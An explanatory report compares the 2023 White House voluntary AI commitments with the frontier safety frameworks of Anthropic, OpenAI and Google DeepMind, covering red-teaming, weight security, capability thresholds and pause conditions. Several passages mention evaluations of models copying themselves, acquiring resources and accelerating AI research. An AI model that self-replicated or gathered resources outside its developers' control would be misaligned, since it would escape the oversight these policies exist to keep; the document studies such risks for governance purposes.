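# The 2023 White House AI Commitments and the Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks

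## What did AI companies promise the White House in 2023?

On 21 July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to US President Joe Biden's administration about how they would test, protect and describe their most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the seven as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 12 September, the White House announced eight more signatories: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

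Within ten months of the first announcement, three of the original seven companies had also published their own frontier safety frameworks: Anthropic in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google, through its laboratory Google DeepMind, in May 2024. A frontier safety framework ("framework" for short) is a policy that sets out which abilities in a model would be dangerous, how the company will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. The White House commitments and the frameworks both mainly cover frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the highest level of capability at the time. They differ most in what a company has to do after a bad test result.

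The administration had little else to offer when it announced the commitments. In May 2023 the President and Vice President Kamala Harris had called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The administration was preparing an executive order and hoped for legislation. In *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advised clients that binding rules would take time and that the commitments provided some accountability in the meantime. Scharre, Depp and Fist (2023) annotated the announcement for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. They pointed out that the seven signatories included most of the organisations with the expertise and computing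 power to build a frontier system.

### The eight commitments

The official text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, which groups the commitments under safety (the first two), security (the next two) and trust (the rest). The companies undertook to:

1. red-team their models, with their own staff and with outsiders, for misuse, societal risks and threats to national security;
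2. work towards sharing information with each other and with governments about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards;
3. invest in protecting unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
5. develop watermarks or similar means by which users can recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. report publicly on what their models can do, where they fall short and what uses suit them;
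7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias, discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build frontier systems that help with problems such as climate change and the early detection of cancer.

The first, third and sixth have the closest counterparts in the later frameworks.

In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model do harm or reveal dangerous abilities. The companies agreed to develop a detailed red-teaming regime for all major public releases of new models within scope, drawing on independent experts, and to give "significant attention" to five subjects. The first is how a model might make it easier to design, acquire or use biological, chemical or radiological weapons. The second is cyber capability, such as help in finding and exploiting software flaws, which the companies acknowledged defenders can also use. The third is the effects of a model using tools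 or interacting with other systems, including controlling physical equipment. The fourth is whether a model can copy itself, or "self-replicate". The fifth is bias and discrimination.

The July fact sheet says the companies will test their systems "before their release", but the numbered commitment on testing sets no such deadline. The sixth commitment does refer to adversarial testing of a model's "fitness for deployment", which makes little sense unless the tests come before deployment.

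Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. In the third commitment, the companies promised to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property. They would limit access to people whose jobs require it, run an insider-threat detection programme as strong as the one protecting their most valuable trade secrets, and store and use the weights in a suitably secure environment. Much of this was already in their interest because training a frontier model cost tens of millions of dollars, as Tim Fist noted in Scharre and colleagues' commentary. Fist worried that a company could adopt a security measure on paper without taking it far enough to stop a serious thief. The commitment doesn't specify a security standard or the class of attacker that the defences must withstand.

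The companies promised to publish a report with every significant new public release within scope. Each report, usually called a system card or model card, was to cover the model's safety evaluations, its important performance limits, the results of adversarial testing, and its bearing on bias, fairness and other societal risks. The one exception is that a company needs to disclose evaluations of dangerous capabilities only as far as disclosure is "responsible". This is reasonable, since a full account of how a model helps with a pathogen could help someone who wants to cause harm, but it lets the company decide what the public learns about the most serious tests.

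### Which models, and for how long

Where the July commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of models that a new one had to surpass, so every product then on sale was exempt from these promises. Davis Wright Tremaine told clients that the promises covered only the next generation of models. Fist likewise read them as excluding any model no more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, as well as narrow systems without GPT-4's breadth. The limit did not apply to promises that mention no particular model, such as information sharing and research on societal risks.

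"Current" is ambiguous here. If it means July 2023, the commitments cover more and more models as the industry moves past GPT-4. If it means the day of each release, they cover only a model more powerful than any other on the market, and a company whose model ranks second would not have to red-team it or publish a report on it. The list of examples suggests the first reading but doesn't settle the question.

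For the second group of companies the White House changed the wording. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, keeps the same eight headings and most of the same sentences, with these differences:

| | July 2023 | September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More powerful than the current industry frontier | More powerful than the signing company's own most advanced model |
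| Five red-teaming subjects | Significant attention to each | Significant attention "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case" |
| Privacy law and contracts | No specific qualifier | Red-teaming and information sharing have to be consistent with both |
| Role of the company | No qualifier | Responsibilities differ with a company's place in AI development |

The new scope clause closed a gap in the July wording. A company whose best model trailed GPT-4 could have signed in July and then released a better model that still trailed GPT-4, and the commitments would not have applied to it. The September wording covers that release. The other changes loosen the text, mostly in ways that suit a more mixed group of signatories, some of which mainly built on other companies' models. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues)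 says the White House modified the scope of the commitments in September. Neither version of the commitments makes clear whether the first seven companies also adopted the new wording.

In both versions, the companies "intend" to keep the commitments until binding rules on "substantially the same issues" take effect. Neither version sets an end date or assigns anyone to decide whether a regulation is similar enough, or whether a single state's law would count. The commitments also do not depend on the administration that obtained them. President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues observe that this did not undo the commitments. In August 2025, Anthropic still listed them among the voluntary commitments it was working to meet.

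In July, the White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and said that managing the risks would take new laws, oversight and enforcement. In September, it called them a bridge to government action. In the commentary by Scharre and colleagues, Paul Scharre agreed that the commitments were a valuable first step, provided that binding regulation came next.

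### What the companies did not promise

Three things are missing from both versions of the text, and all three are central to the frameworks.

None of the commitments sets a capability threshold, which is a stated level of dangerous ability that would require stronger safeguards or a halt. For example, the companies agreed to examine whether a model could help with a biological weapon, without agreeing on how much help would be too much.

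None of the commitments requires a company to withhold a model, whatever its tests find. The introduction to the July text includes a duty to make sure products are safe before releasing them to the public, but describes that duty as testing, assessing risks and publishing results. A company could test a model, find that it gave substantial help to someone planning a poisoning, publish as much as it thought responsible and release the model anyway without clearly breaking any commitment. The promise it would come closest to breaking is a general one, under the seventh commitment, to work "to proactively manage the risks of AI".

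No company promised the White House that it would write a safety framework. That promise came in May 2024, when companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.

Within weeks of the July announcement, Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien described the second gap in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post on the blog of GovAI, which researches AI governance. They thought it natural to assume that red-team results would inform the decision to release a model, but they could find no formal process for this. The commitments left open whether senior managers would have to see the results before deciding, and whether outside experts would test the version that the company was about to release or an earlier one that might still change in training.

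Ee and O'Brien were equally struck by the silence on open-sourcing, the practice of letting anyone download a model and modify it. Meta did this with some of its most advanced models and most of the other signatories were more reluctant, so they were not surprised that the seven companies had failed to agree on a rule. The fact sheet says just that companies should release model weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered". Scharre was harsher and called that line a gaping hole. Meta had released its model Llama 2 the week before, and an uncensored variant had appeared online within a day. The objection is strong, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards that red-teaming helped to build. A company can therefore keep the first commitment but defeat its purpose by publishing the weights. A lesser omission, noted in both commentaries, was that the watermarking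 promise covers sound and images but not text, the main output of the strongest models at the time.

Ee and O'Brien also welcomed the explicit focus on frontier models, which they considered notable for a White House announcement. They thought official backing might ease fears that antitrust law forbade rival companies to cooperate on safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had already begun to cooperate, launching the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices, five days after the announcement. Amazon, Meta and Inflection were not among its founders. Ee and O'Brien were unsure whether the commitments would help bring about regulation or hinder it, and how much force they would have without legislation.

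The commitments have no enforcement terms and no arrangement for checking compliance. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine saw one indirect route to enforcement through the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices and has sometimes treated a company's broken public promise as deception. Such a case would need a specific promise, and most of the commitments are vague. Wang and colleagues found no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough, so they had to divide the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators of their own to grade the signatories.

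### What a frontier safety framework is

The clearest early definition of a framework comes from ARC Evals, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and that now goes by the name METR. It called such a document a responsible scaling policy, "scaling" being the building of ever more capable systems. In METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published in September 2023, the group explained that a developer uses the policy to specify what level of capability it can handle safely with its present protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to go on deploying or scaling until those protections improve. A good policy, in its view, has five components:

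- limits: the specific observations about dangerous capabilities that would show it is, or might well be, unsafe to continue;
- protections: the present safeguards that are necessary to contain catastrophic risks;
- evaluation: the procedures for catching early warning signs that a model is nearing a limit;
- response: a readiness to pause further capability improvements, and to handle a dangerous model with due caution, if protections cannot catch up quickly;
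- accountability: the means by which the developer makes sure that it carries out the policy, and by which others can check, criticise and see how the policy changes.

ARC Evals illustrated the idea with biological weapons. A future model might be able to guide a would-be terrorist through detailed laboratory protocols. A developer with a framework commits to testing for that ability. If it finds the ability, it needs to prevent users inside and outside the company from getting such help, and to protect the model's weights from theft. If it can't prevent this misuse, it does not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it can't protect the weights, it secures them as well as it can and develops no more models with that ability until its security is good enough.

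The difference between the White House commitments and the kind of policy ARC Evals described is clearest on self-replication, which both cover. ARC Evals noted that "self-replication" on the White House's red-teaming list meant the same capability it studied itself, a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles. To keep the White House commitment, a company has to give that ability significant attention. Under the kind of policy ARC Evals described, a company that found the ability before having adequate security would have to confine the model to extremely secure settings, pause development, or both.

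ARC Evals acknowledged that such policies had weaknesses. The science of testing for catastrophic risks was very new, and tests might miss a real danger or raise constant false alarms. Careless developers might also race ahead if careful ones slowed down. The group therefore allowed a developer, in some scenarios, to keep scaling if it judged its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other remedies, but the developer had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that continuing to scale was no longer safe. This is a large exception, since the developer itself judges when it applies. The group also expected voluntary promises to be insufficient and did not intend them to replace regulation.

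The safety frameworks that companies have since published differ in what they include. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks as of December 2025. Nine had capability thresholds, and eight had conditions for halting model development. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both, while Cohere's and Naver's had neither.

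## Did the White House commitments lead companies to write safety frameworks?

The White House commitments were only part of the reason companies wrote safety frameworks. They came before all three frameworks, but only OpenAI described its framework as a way of keeping the commitments. Anthropic took the idea mainly from ARC Evals. Google DeepMind drew on its own research and on an approach that the British government was promoting.

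| Date | Event | Days after the White House announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make the White House commitments | 0 |
| September 2023 | The UK government asks leading AI companies for their safety policies | |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy | 60 |
| 26 September 2023 | ARC Evals publishes its outline of such policies | 67 |
| 27 October 2023 | The UK government publishes links to the companies' replies | 98 |
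| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework in beta | 150 |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework | 301 |
| 21 May 2024 | The Seoul summit opens | 305 |

Anthropic probably began drafting its policy before July, though it has not said when. The policy ran to more than twenty pages, included a detailed appendix of tests and needed the approval of the company's board, and sixty days is a short time to do all of that.

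### OpenAI's claim to be keeping its promises

OpenAI (2023) called its Preparedness Framework "one more way in which we are meeting our voluntary commitments". No other company drew so direct a link, and the sentence is the best evidence that the commitments led to a framework. It is still fairly weak evidence, because a policy can help a company keep a promise without the promise being the reason for the policy. The remark also comes at the end of the framework's introduction, after a list of OpenAI's other safety work, and in the next sentence OpenAI credited other organisations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies.

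OpenAI's earlier statements were vaguer. In October 2023, OpenAI announced a new team called Preparedness, led by Aleksander Madry, which would write a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". OpenAI opened the announcement with the July commitments and added that its update for the coming UK summit covered some work within their scope, but it did not say that the new policy was part of that work. In the update, OpenAI (2023) already used the name Preparedness Framework. It connected the July commitments with its red-teaming of the image generator DALL-E 3, its system cards and its research on identifying AI-made images, but introduced the framework separately, as an extension of its existing safety work.

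In the update, OpenAI also explains why it avoided the name "Responsible Scaling Policy". A model's abilities can rise sharply without much increase in scale, for instance through better algorithms, and OpenAI wanted a policy that applied whatever the cause. Anthropic and ARC Evals had defined "scaling" broadly enough to include such improvements, so the disagreement was only about the label. By explaining its choice of name, OpenAI acknowledged that it was writing the same kind of document.

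Jack Titus came to a similar view in *Scaling AI Safely*, the Federation of American Scientists' assessment of the first two frameworks. He found OpenAI's framework "structurally similar" to the outline ARC Evals had published. In his short history of these policies, he mentions ARC Evals, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK request, but not the White House commitments.

Amazon, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft also signed the commitments in July 2023 but had no safety framework by May 2024, which suggests that the commitments alone were not enough to produce one. Microsoft took the commitments seriously and reported on them in detail. In *Progress with our AI commitments*, from October 2023, it described enlarging its red team, labelling images from its Bing service as AI-generated, funding outside research and helping to launch the Frontier Model Forum, and it matched each step to a particular White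 House commitment. These steps were a reasonable way to keep the promises, and they did not require a capability threshold or a plan to halt.

### What ARC Evals had worked out before July

Beth Barnes, who ran ARC Evals, described the basic idea in a talk called *Safety evaluations and standards for AI* (2023). A podcast version dates from 26 May 2023, eight weeks before the White House announcement. The talk itself is probably older, because Barnes demonstrated her tests on text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that preceded GPT-4, and called it one of the most capable public models.

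Barnes began by asking why anyone would build a catastrophically dangerous system. She thought that developers would either wrongly believe it was safe or feel they had to go ahead because a rival was about to do something dangerous. A good test could help with both problems. Developers could use it to see when a model had become dangerous, and rival companies could agree to take specific precautions if a model reached a certain level. Companies that had agreed to this would have less reason to fear that the others would overtake them by being careless.

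She expected companies to make conditional promises more readily than unconditional ones, because companies that doubted the danger would not expect to have to act on them soon. The plan was to write good standards before governments became heavily involved, "have some friendly labs sign up to them" and then ask policymakers to make them mandatory.

This is already the central mechanism of a framework, but ARC Evals had not yet turned it into a policy that a company could adopt. An early, undated version of its website suggested that a model able to replicate itself might have to meet requirements for security, monitoring and alignment (behaving as its users and developers intend). It also said that ARC Evals was unsure whether it would establish any standards. The group published its five-part outline only in September 2023, a week after Anthropic's policy appeared.

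In that outline, METR credited Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content and design. Christiano headed the Alignment Research Center, which then housed ARC Evals. METR also thanked Holden Karnofsky, an adviser to the group, for help with framing and language. Karnofsky later wrote in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that he had worked with METR to define these policies and make a public case for them. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he recalled that they had hoped companies would work urgently on safeguards after declaring it unsafe to train certain models without them.

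Anthropic's own account supports the claims of the idea's promoters, who could have overstated its influence. When Anthropic announced its policy, it recognised ARC Evals for "originating and spearheading" the approach that had inspired its own. The policy itself (Anthropic, 2023) also named Christiano and ARC Evals, and thanked the group for "substantial advice and collaboration". One of the policy's thresholds came directly out of this work, and required stricter safeguards for a model that succeeded on half of a set of tasks related to autonomous replication that Anthropic had developed in consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals.

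In *We're not ready*, Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He had spent much of the previous few months trying to get responsible scaling policies adopted. This may help explain why Anthropic moved first.

Anthropic named a second influence, "emerging government policy proposals" in the UK, the EU and the US. The US proposals could include the White House commitments, but Anthropic doesn't say so. It mentions the commitments by name only when discussing precautions for its existing models that overlap with what it had already promised. Anthropic was also interested in testing before the commitments. Its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (June 2023) told a US government agency that no robust process existed for evaluating advanced AI, and called for better evaluations and an auditing framework.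 ARC Evals is therefore the best explanation for Anthropic's policy. The White House may have led Anthropic to publish the policy sooner, but nothing Anthropic has written shows this.

### The British request

In September 2023, the UK's Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to describe their safety policies before the government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists nine areas for the companies to cover. Most of them resemble the White House commitments: red-teaming, model reports, security for weights, marks on AI-generated content and so on. The first on the list, responsible capability scaling, has no counterpart there. According to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, it meant that a company would set out in advance:

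- which risks it would monitor;
- whom it would notify if it found them;
- at what level of dangerous capability it would slow or pause its work.

The British government was thus asking about almost exactly what the White House had left out. But it did not invent the practice, and said that several companies were already putting it into action. By then ARC Evals had been consulting "several parties" about such policies, and the footnote to that remark cites a speech by Donelan and Anthropic's announcement. The British request seems likely to have spread ARC Evals' idea to companies that had not yet adopted it, in which case the UK and ARC Evals are hardly separate explanations.

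The request came too late to matter much for Anthropic, which published its policy the same month. But in its reply to the UK, Anthropic welcomed the government's support for responsible capability scaling, said it agreed that such a protocol was key and wanted all frontier developers to adopt one, and then wrote that "this motivated" the publication of its policy. "This" could mean the government's advocacy or Anthropic's own belief in the protocol. The second reading fits better with the credit Anthropic gave to ARC Evals five weeks earlier.

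The request mattered more for Google DeepMind. Its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) sketched a system that the company was "exploring" for future models. Before training a model, the company would assign it to a risk category by comparing its expected performance with that of earlier models. During training, the company would watch for abilities beyond the forecast. After training, it would apply the safeguards recommended for that category, which an expert committee could relax if the evidence allowed. The May 2024 framework differs in its details but keeps the plan to test for dangerous abilities and match the safeguards to the results.

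In the same reply, Google DeepMind said it had widened its rewards for people who report security flaws "in line with" the fourth White House commitment. It described better safety evaluations as one of the key promises made to the White House. But it called the commitments as a whole a "baseline" and said the industry needed to identify further practices to add to them. It presented its planned framework as preparation for more dangerous models and did not connect it with any of its July promises.

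The finished documents follow the same pattern. The main text of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) cites "the broader conversation on Responsible Capability Scaling", using the British name, and does not mention the White House. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) doesn't mention it either. It describes the framework as building on the company's own research into evaluating dangerous capabilities, and as a way of continuing to meet Google's 2018 AI Principles.

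Some of that research predated the White House commitments. In its reply to the UK, Google DeepMind referred to its recent work on evaluation for extreme risks, the subject of a May 2023 paper by Toby Shevlane and colleagues. By then the company already had a team exploring frameworks. The best explanation is therefore that its researchers supplied much of the framework's substance, and the British request gave it an occasion to set out a plan in public. The company published the framework four days before the Seoul summit, which suggests that this second summit served as a deadline, although the company did not say so.

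### Tests that came before both sets of promises

The White House commitments and the frameworks resemble each other partly because both drew on what some companies were already doing. In its October 2023 update, OpenAI described the tests that outsiders had carried out on GPT-4 before its release that March. They covered four subjects:

- **Weapons.** GPT-4 alone was not enough to let someone develop or acquire a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could shorten the research, in some cases by several hours compared with a traditional search engine, without loss of accuracy.
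- **Cyber capability.** The model could explain some software flaws if the code was short, but was poor at building attacks that exploited them. Given background on a target, it could draft realistic deceptive messages.
- **Tool use.** Testers examined the risks that arise when a model uses other software.
- **Self-replication.** ARC Evals found early versions of the model ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources.

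These are the first four of the White House's five red-teaming subjects, in the same order. OpenAI wrote its description after signing the commitments and may have arranged it to match them, but the testing took place months before the signing. On this point, the companies probably influenced the White House. ARC Evals contributed to both sets of promises, since it had already run the replication test that the White House then asked for.

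OpenAI also had a body that could stop a release, the Deployment Safety Board it had set up with Microsoft, its main partner. The board had to approve any model above a certain level of capability before either company could deploy it. GPT-4 was the first such model. OpenAI noted that the board shared some features with responsible scaling policies, such as a focus on the most capable systems, and said that lessons from the GPT-4 review would shape the Preparedness Framework. But the board ruled only on deployment, not on whether to train a model.

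Existing practice does not explain why the frameworks set out in advance how a developer would respond to dangerous capabilities. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a paper published by GovAI, noted that ARC Evals had tested GPT-4, Claude and Claude 2 and found no sufficiently dangerous capabilities in the versions it saw. It remained unclear what a developer should do if tests did find such capabilities, and ARC Evals had been proposing that developers decide this beforehand. Existing practice was also not enough to produce a framework at Microsoft, which had taken part in the same safety board as OpenAI but still had none by May 2024.

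Several factors explain OpenAI's safety framework. Its own testing and the safety board provided much of the material, and the policies of ARC Evals and Anthropic provided a model for organising it. The White House commitments gave OpenAI a public promise it could link the framework to. The framework is connected to the commitments, but more loosely than OpenAI's sentence about "meeting" them suggests.

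### From three companies to sixteen

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to publishing safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in early 2025. Four more joined later. Besides the three companies that already had frameworks, the original sixteen included Meta, France's Mistral AI, Elon Musk's xAI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

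The Seoul commitments reproduce the main parts of the existing frameworks. As quoted in Karnofsky's paper for the Carnegie Endowment, they require each company to set thresholds at which severe risks would become "intolerable" unless reduced. The company must explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples, and consult trusted outsiders, including its home government where appropriate. It must also check how close its models are to the thresholds, and say how it will keep the risks below them and what it will do if it fails. In the extreme case, the signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company chooses its own thresholds, so it also decides what would count as an extreme case.

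Observers recognised the source at once. *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*, in the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, said that the promises amounted to Responsible Scaling Policies. It called such policies a useful layer of defence but warned that companies could break them without serious consequences. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the forum LessWrong, was more favourable, describing the commitment as perhaps the best available short of everyone adopting a specific policy. It complained, however, that people paid almost no attention to what the existing policies contained or whether companies followed them.

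Peter Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes a general path by which safety rules develop: individual companies adopt internal policies, governments and industry turn them into broader commitments, and law may follow. It gives Anthropic's policy as an example of the first stage and both the White House and Seoul commitments as examples of the second. The Seoul commitments fit this order well, but the White House commitments came two months before Anthropic's policy. Meta had spent ten months under the White House commitments without publishing a framework, and it agreed to write one only when governments specifically asked for one.

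## What did the frameworks keep from the commitments, and what did they change?

The three frameworks kept the White House commitments on testing for dangerous capabilities and protecting model weights. They left out watermarking, research on bias and privacy, and work on society's greatest challenges. They also added rules on when a company has to hold a model back. The companies have since rewritten many of those rules, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its competitors did not.

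### How the first versions worked

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each level paired a degree of danger with a set of safeguards. A chess program was ASL-1 and needed no safeguards. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to add much to the risk. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It did not yet define ASL-4 but promised to do so before training an ASL-3 model.

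Anthropic had to have "containment measures", mainly security, in place before it could train a model at a given level, and "deployment measures" before anyone, including its own staff, could use the model. If it became able to build models faster than it could meet these requirements, it promised to pause training, delay deployment or both. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The policy let Anthropic loosen the rules, after consulting governments, only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

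OpenAI rated models "low", "medium", "high" or "critical" in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included self-replication and AI research. In each category, it scored a model without safeguards and again with them. The tests without safeguards included versions OpenAI had trained further for the misuse in question. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its score with safeguards was "medium" or below, and develop it further only if that score was "high" or below. A score of "high" without safeguards required stronger security against theft.

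This left much to OpenAI's judgement of its own safeguards, which could include restricting a model to trusted users. An internal advisory group made recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate made the decisions and could do so without the group. The board could overrule those decisions.

Google DeepMind defined Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. It would run "early warning" tests to detect whether a model might reach a CCL before the next round of testing. If the tests showed that it might, the company would write a response plan. If suitable safeguards were not ready, it would pause deployment or development "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests.

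That alternative weakens the promise to stop, because a company under commercial pressure could choose more testing. The stated purpose of the protocols limits the choice somewhat, since they had to ensure that appropriate security was in place by the time a model reached a CCL, and appropriate safeguards by the time Google DeepMind deployed it. But the company had not yet decided what was appropriate. It described five levels of security and four of deployment safeguards without matching them to the CCLs. It called the framework exploratory and aimed to implement it by early 2025.

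All three companies linked testing to "effective compute", which is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training techniques had not improved. OpenAI promised to test whenever effective compute more than doubled, and Anthropic at every fourfold increase. Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase. If effective compute grew a hundredfold between one model and the next, OpenAI would test about six times, Anthropic three times and Google DeepMind twice.

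The interval between tests matters less when the tests give earlier warning. Anthropic wanted its tests to trigger while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided triggering one test could then have its effective compute increased fourfold before the next test and still be below that level. Google DeepMind promised an adequate buffer but gave no figure, so outsiders could not tell whether its longer interval was safe.

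### Which commitments carried over

The table compares the eight White House commitments with the first version of each framework. "Absent" means only that the framework does not cover the subject, which the company may have addressed elsewhere.

| White House commitment | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Weapons, cyber, self-replication | Weapons, cyber, persuasion, autonomy | Biology, cyber, autonomy, AI research |
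| 2. Information sharing | Incidents and red-team results, from ASL-3 | Access for outside researchers and governments | Exploring when to alert outside bodies |
| 3. Weight security | Stricter at each level | Stricter from "high" | Five levels, not yet matched to CCLs |
| 4. Rewards for finding weaknesses | Reporting channels and bug bounties | Absent | Absent |
| 5. Watermarking | Absent | Absent | Absent |
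| 6. Public reports | Model cards, and test results where possible | System cards, as an existing practice | Absent |
| 7. Research on societal risks | Left to other work | Left to other work | Absent |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The red-teaming subjects carried over with some changes. Anthropic and OpenAI added nuclear weapons to the White House's list, while Google DeepMind began with biology alone and said its existing tests covered the rest. None of the three kept bias as a subject for these tests. All three added a model's ability to speed up AI research, although Anthropic mentioned it only in its early thoughts about ASL-4.

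Anthropic also addressed the open release of model weights, which the White House text did not cover. If it planned to release an ASL-3 model's weights, its red-teamers had to test the model as it would be released, assuming that outsiders could modify it freely. Anthropic warned that passing this test might be "difficult or impossible". In practice, the requirement came close to a ban on openly releasing a model with dangerous capabilities.

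Anthropic wrote that the ASL-2 deployment measures in its policy "overlap substantially with the White House voluntary commitments". These measures included model cards, channels for reporting weaknesses and training models to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic called its security measures a "superset" of what it had promised, and its rules for protecting weights repeat the White House wording almost exactly. One difference is that Anthropic applied these measures to Claude 2, which the July commitments had exempted.

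The overlap is limited to ASL-2, the safeguards for models that Anthropic did not consider dangerous. The stricter ASL-3 safeguards and the pledge to pause go well beyond anything the White House obtained. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contains a stronger statement, that the policy "also helps satisfy" the White House commitments. OpenAI makes a similar claim about its own framework. But Anthropic's first version doesn't include the statement, so it is weak evidence of why the company wrote the policy.

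### One test result under four documents

Suppose a company tests a new model without safeguards and finds that it gives amateurs substantial help towards a known biological weapon.

Under the White House commitments, the company has already met its main duty by running the test. It still has to protect the unreleased weights, work towards telling governments about the danger and publish a report with any release, but the commitments don't clearly forbid the release.

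Under Anthropic's first policy, if the company discovers during training that a model is ASL-3, it can continue only if it already has ASL-3 security and has defined ASL-4. If it lacks that security, it must stop training and lock down the weights, and senior staff must consider deleting them. Before a general release, leading experts must try and fail to get dangerous help from the model with its safeguards on. Anthropic expected this testing to take at least "many dozens of hours" for each subject.

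**OpenAI's first framework.** The result depends on what "amateur" means. If the model can help anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, it scores "high" before safeguards are applied. OpenAI can keep developing it under tighter security, but cannot deploy it until safeguards bring the score down to "medium". If the model can help anyone at all, it scores "critical", and OpenAI must also halt development, apart from work on safety, until safeguards bring the score down to "high".

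Under Google DeepMind's first framework, the model has probably reached the critical capability level (CCL) called "Bio amateur enablement level 1", which covers significant help to non-experts with known biological threats. The company cannot deploy the model without appropriate safeguards, but it chooses them after seeing the result. It may also have to stop development if its security is inadequate.

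All three frameworks would therefore prevent the company from releasing the model without further safeguards. They differ more over training. Anthropic set the clearest condition for stopping training, while OpenAI could keep training a model that helped people who had a basic knowledge of biology.

### OpenAI's second version

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which now tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of its dangers needed society-wide solutions. Fortune (2025) reported that the company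 would instead restrict political uses through its terms of service and monitor for violations.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, found this argument "entirely unpersuasive". In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he accepted that society had to respond to many forms of persuasion, but did not think this excused OpenAI. He pointed out that the company had earlier defined "critical" persuasion as the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Mowshowitz is right about that extreme case. Terms of service may be enough for a model that writes a good opinion article, but OpenAI had described a model at the "critical" level as a powerful weapon for controlling nation states.

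The subject has since returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which includes "harmful manipulation" among its risk tiers. OpenAI published this separate framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the EU, while calling the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach.

The second version also dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI said had played no operational part in its work. Under the first version, OpenAI could already release a model with "high" capabilities if safeguards brought its risk score down to "medium" or below. Fortune therefore made the change in release policy sound larger than it was when it reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models after previously refusing to release anything above "medium". OpenAI did, however, give up a fixed score for the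 risk that remained after safeguards. It now requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and its leadership decides whether they do.

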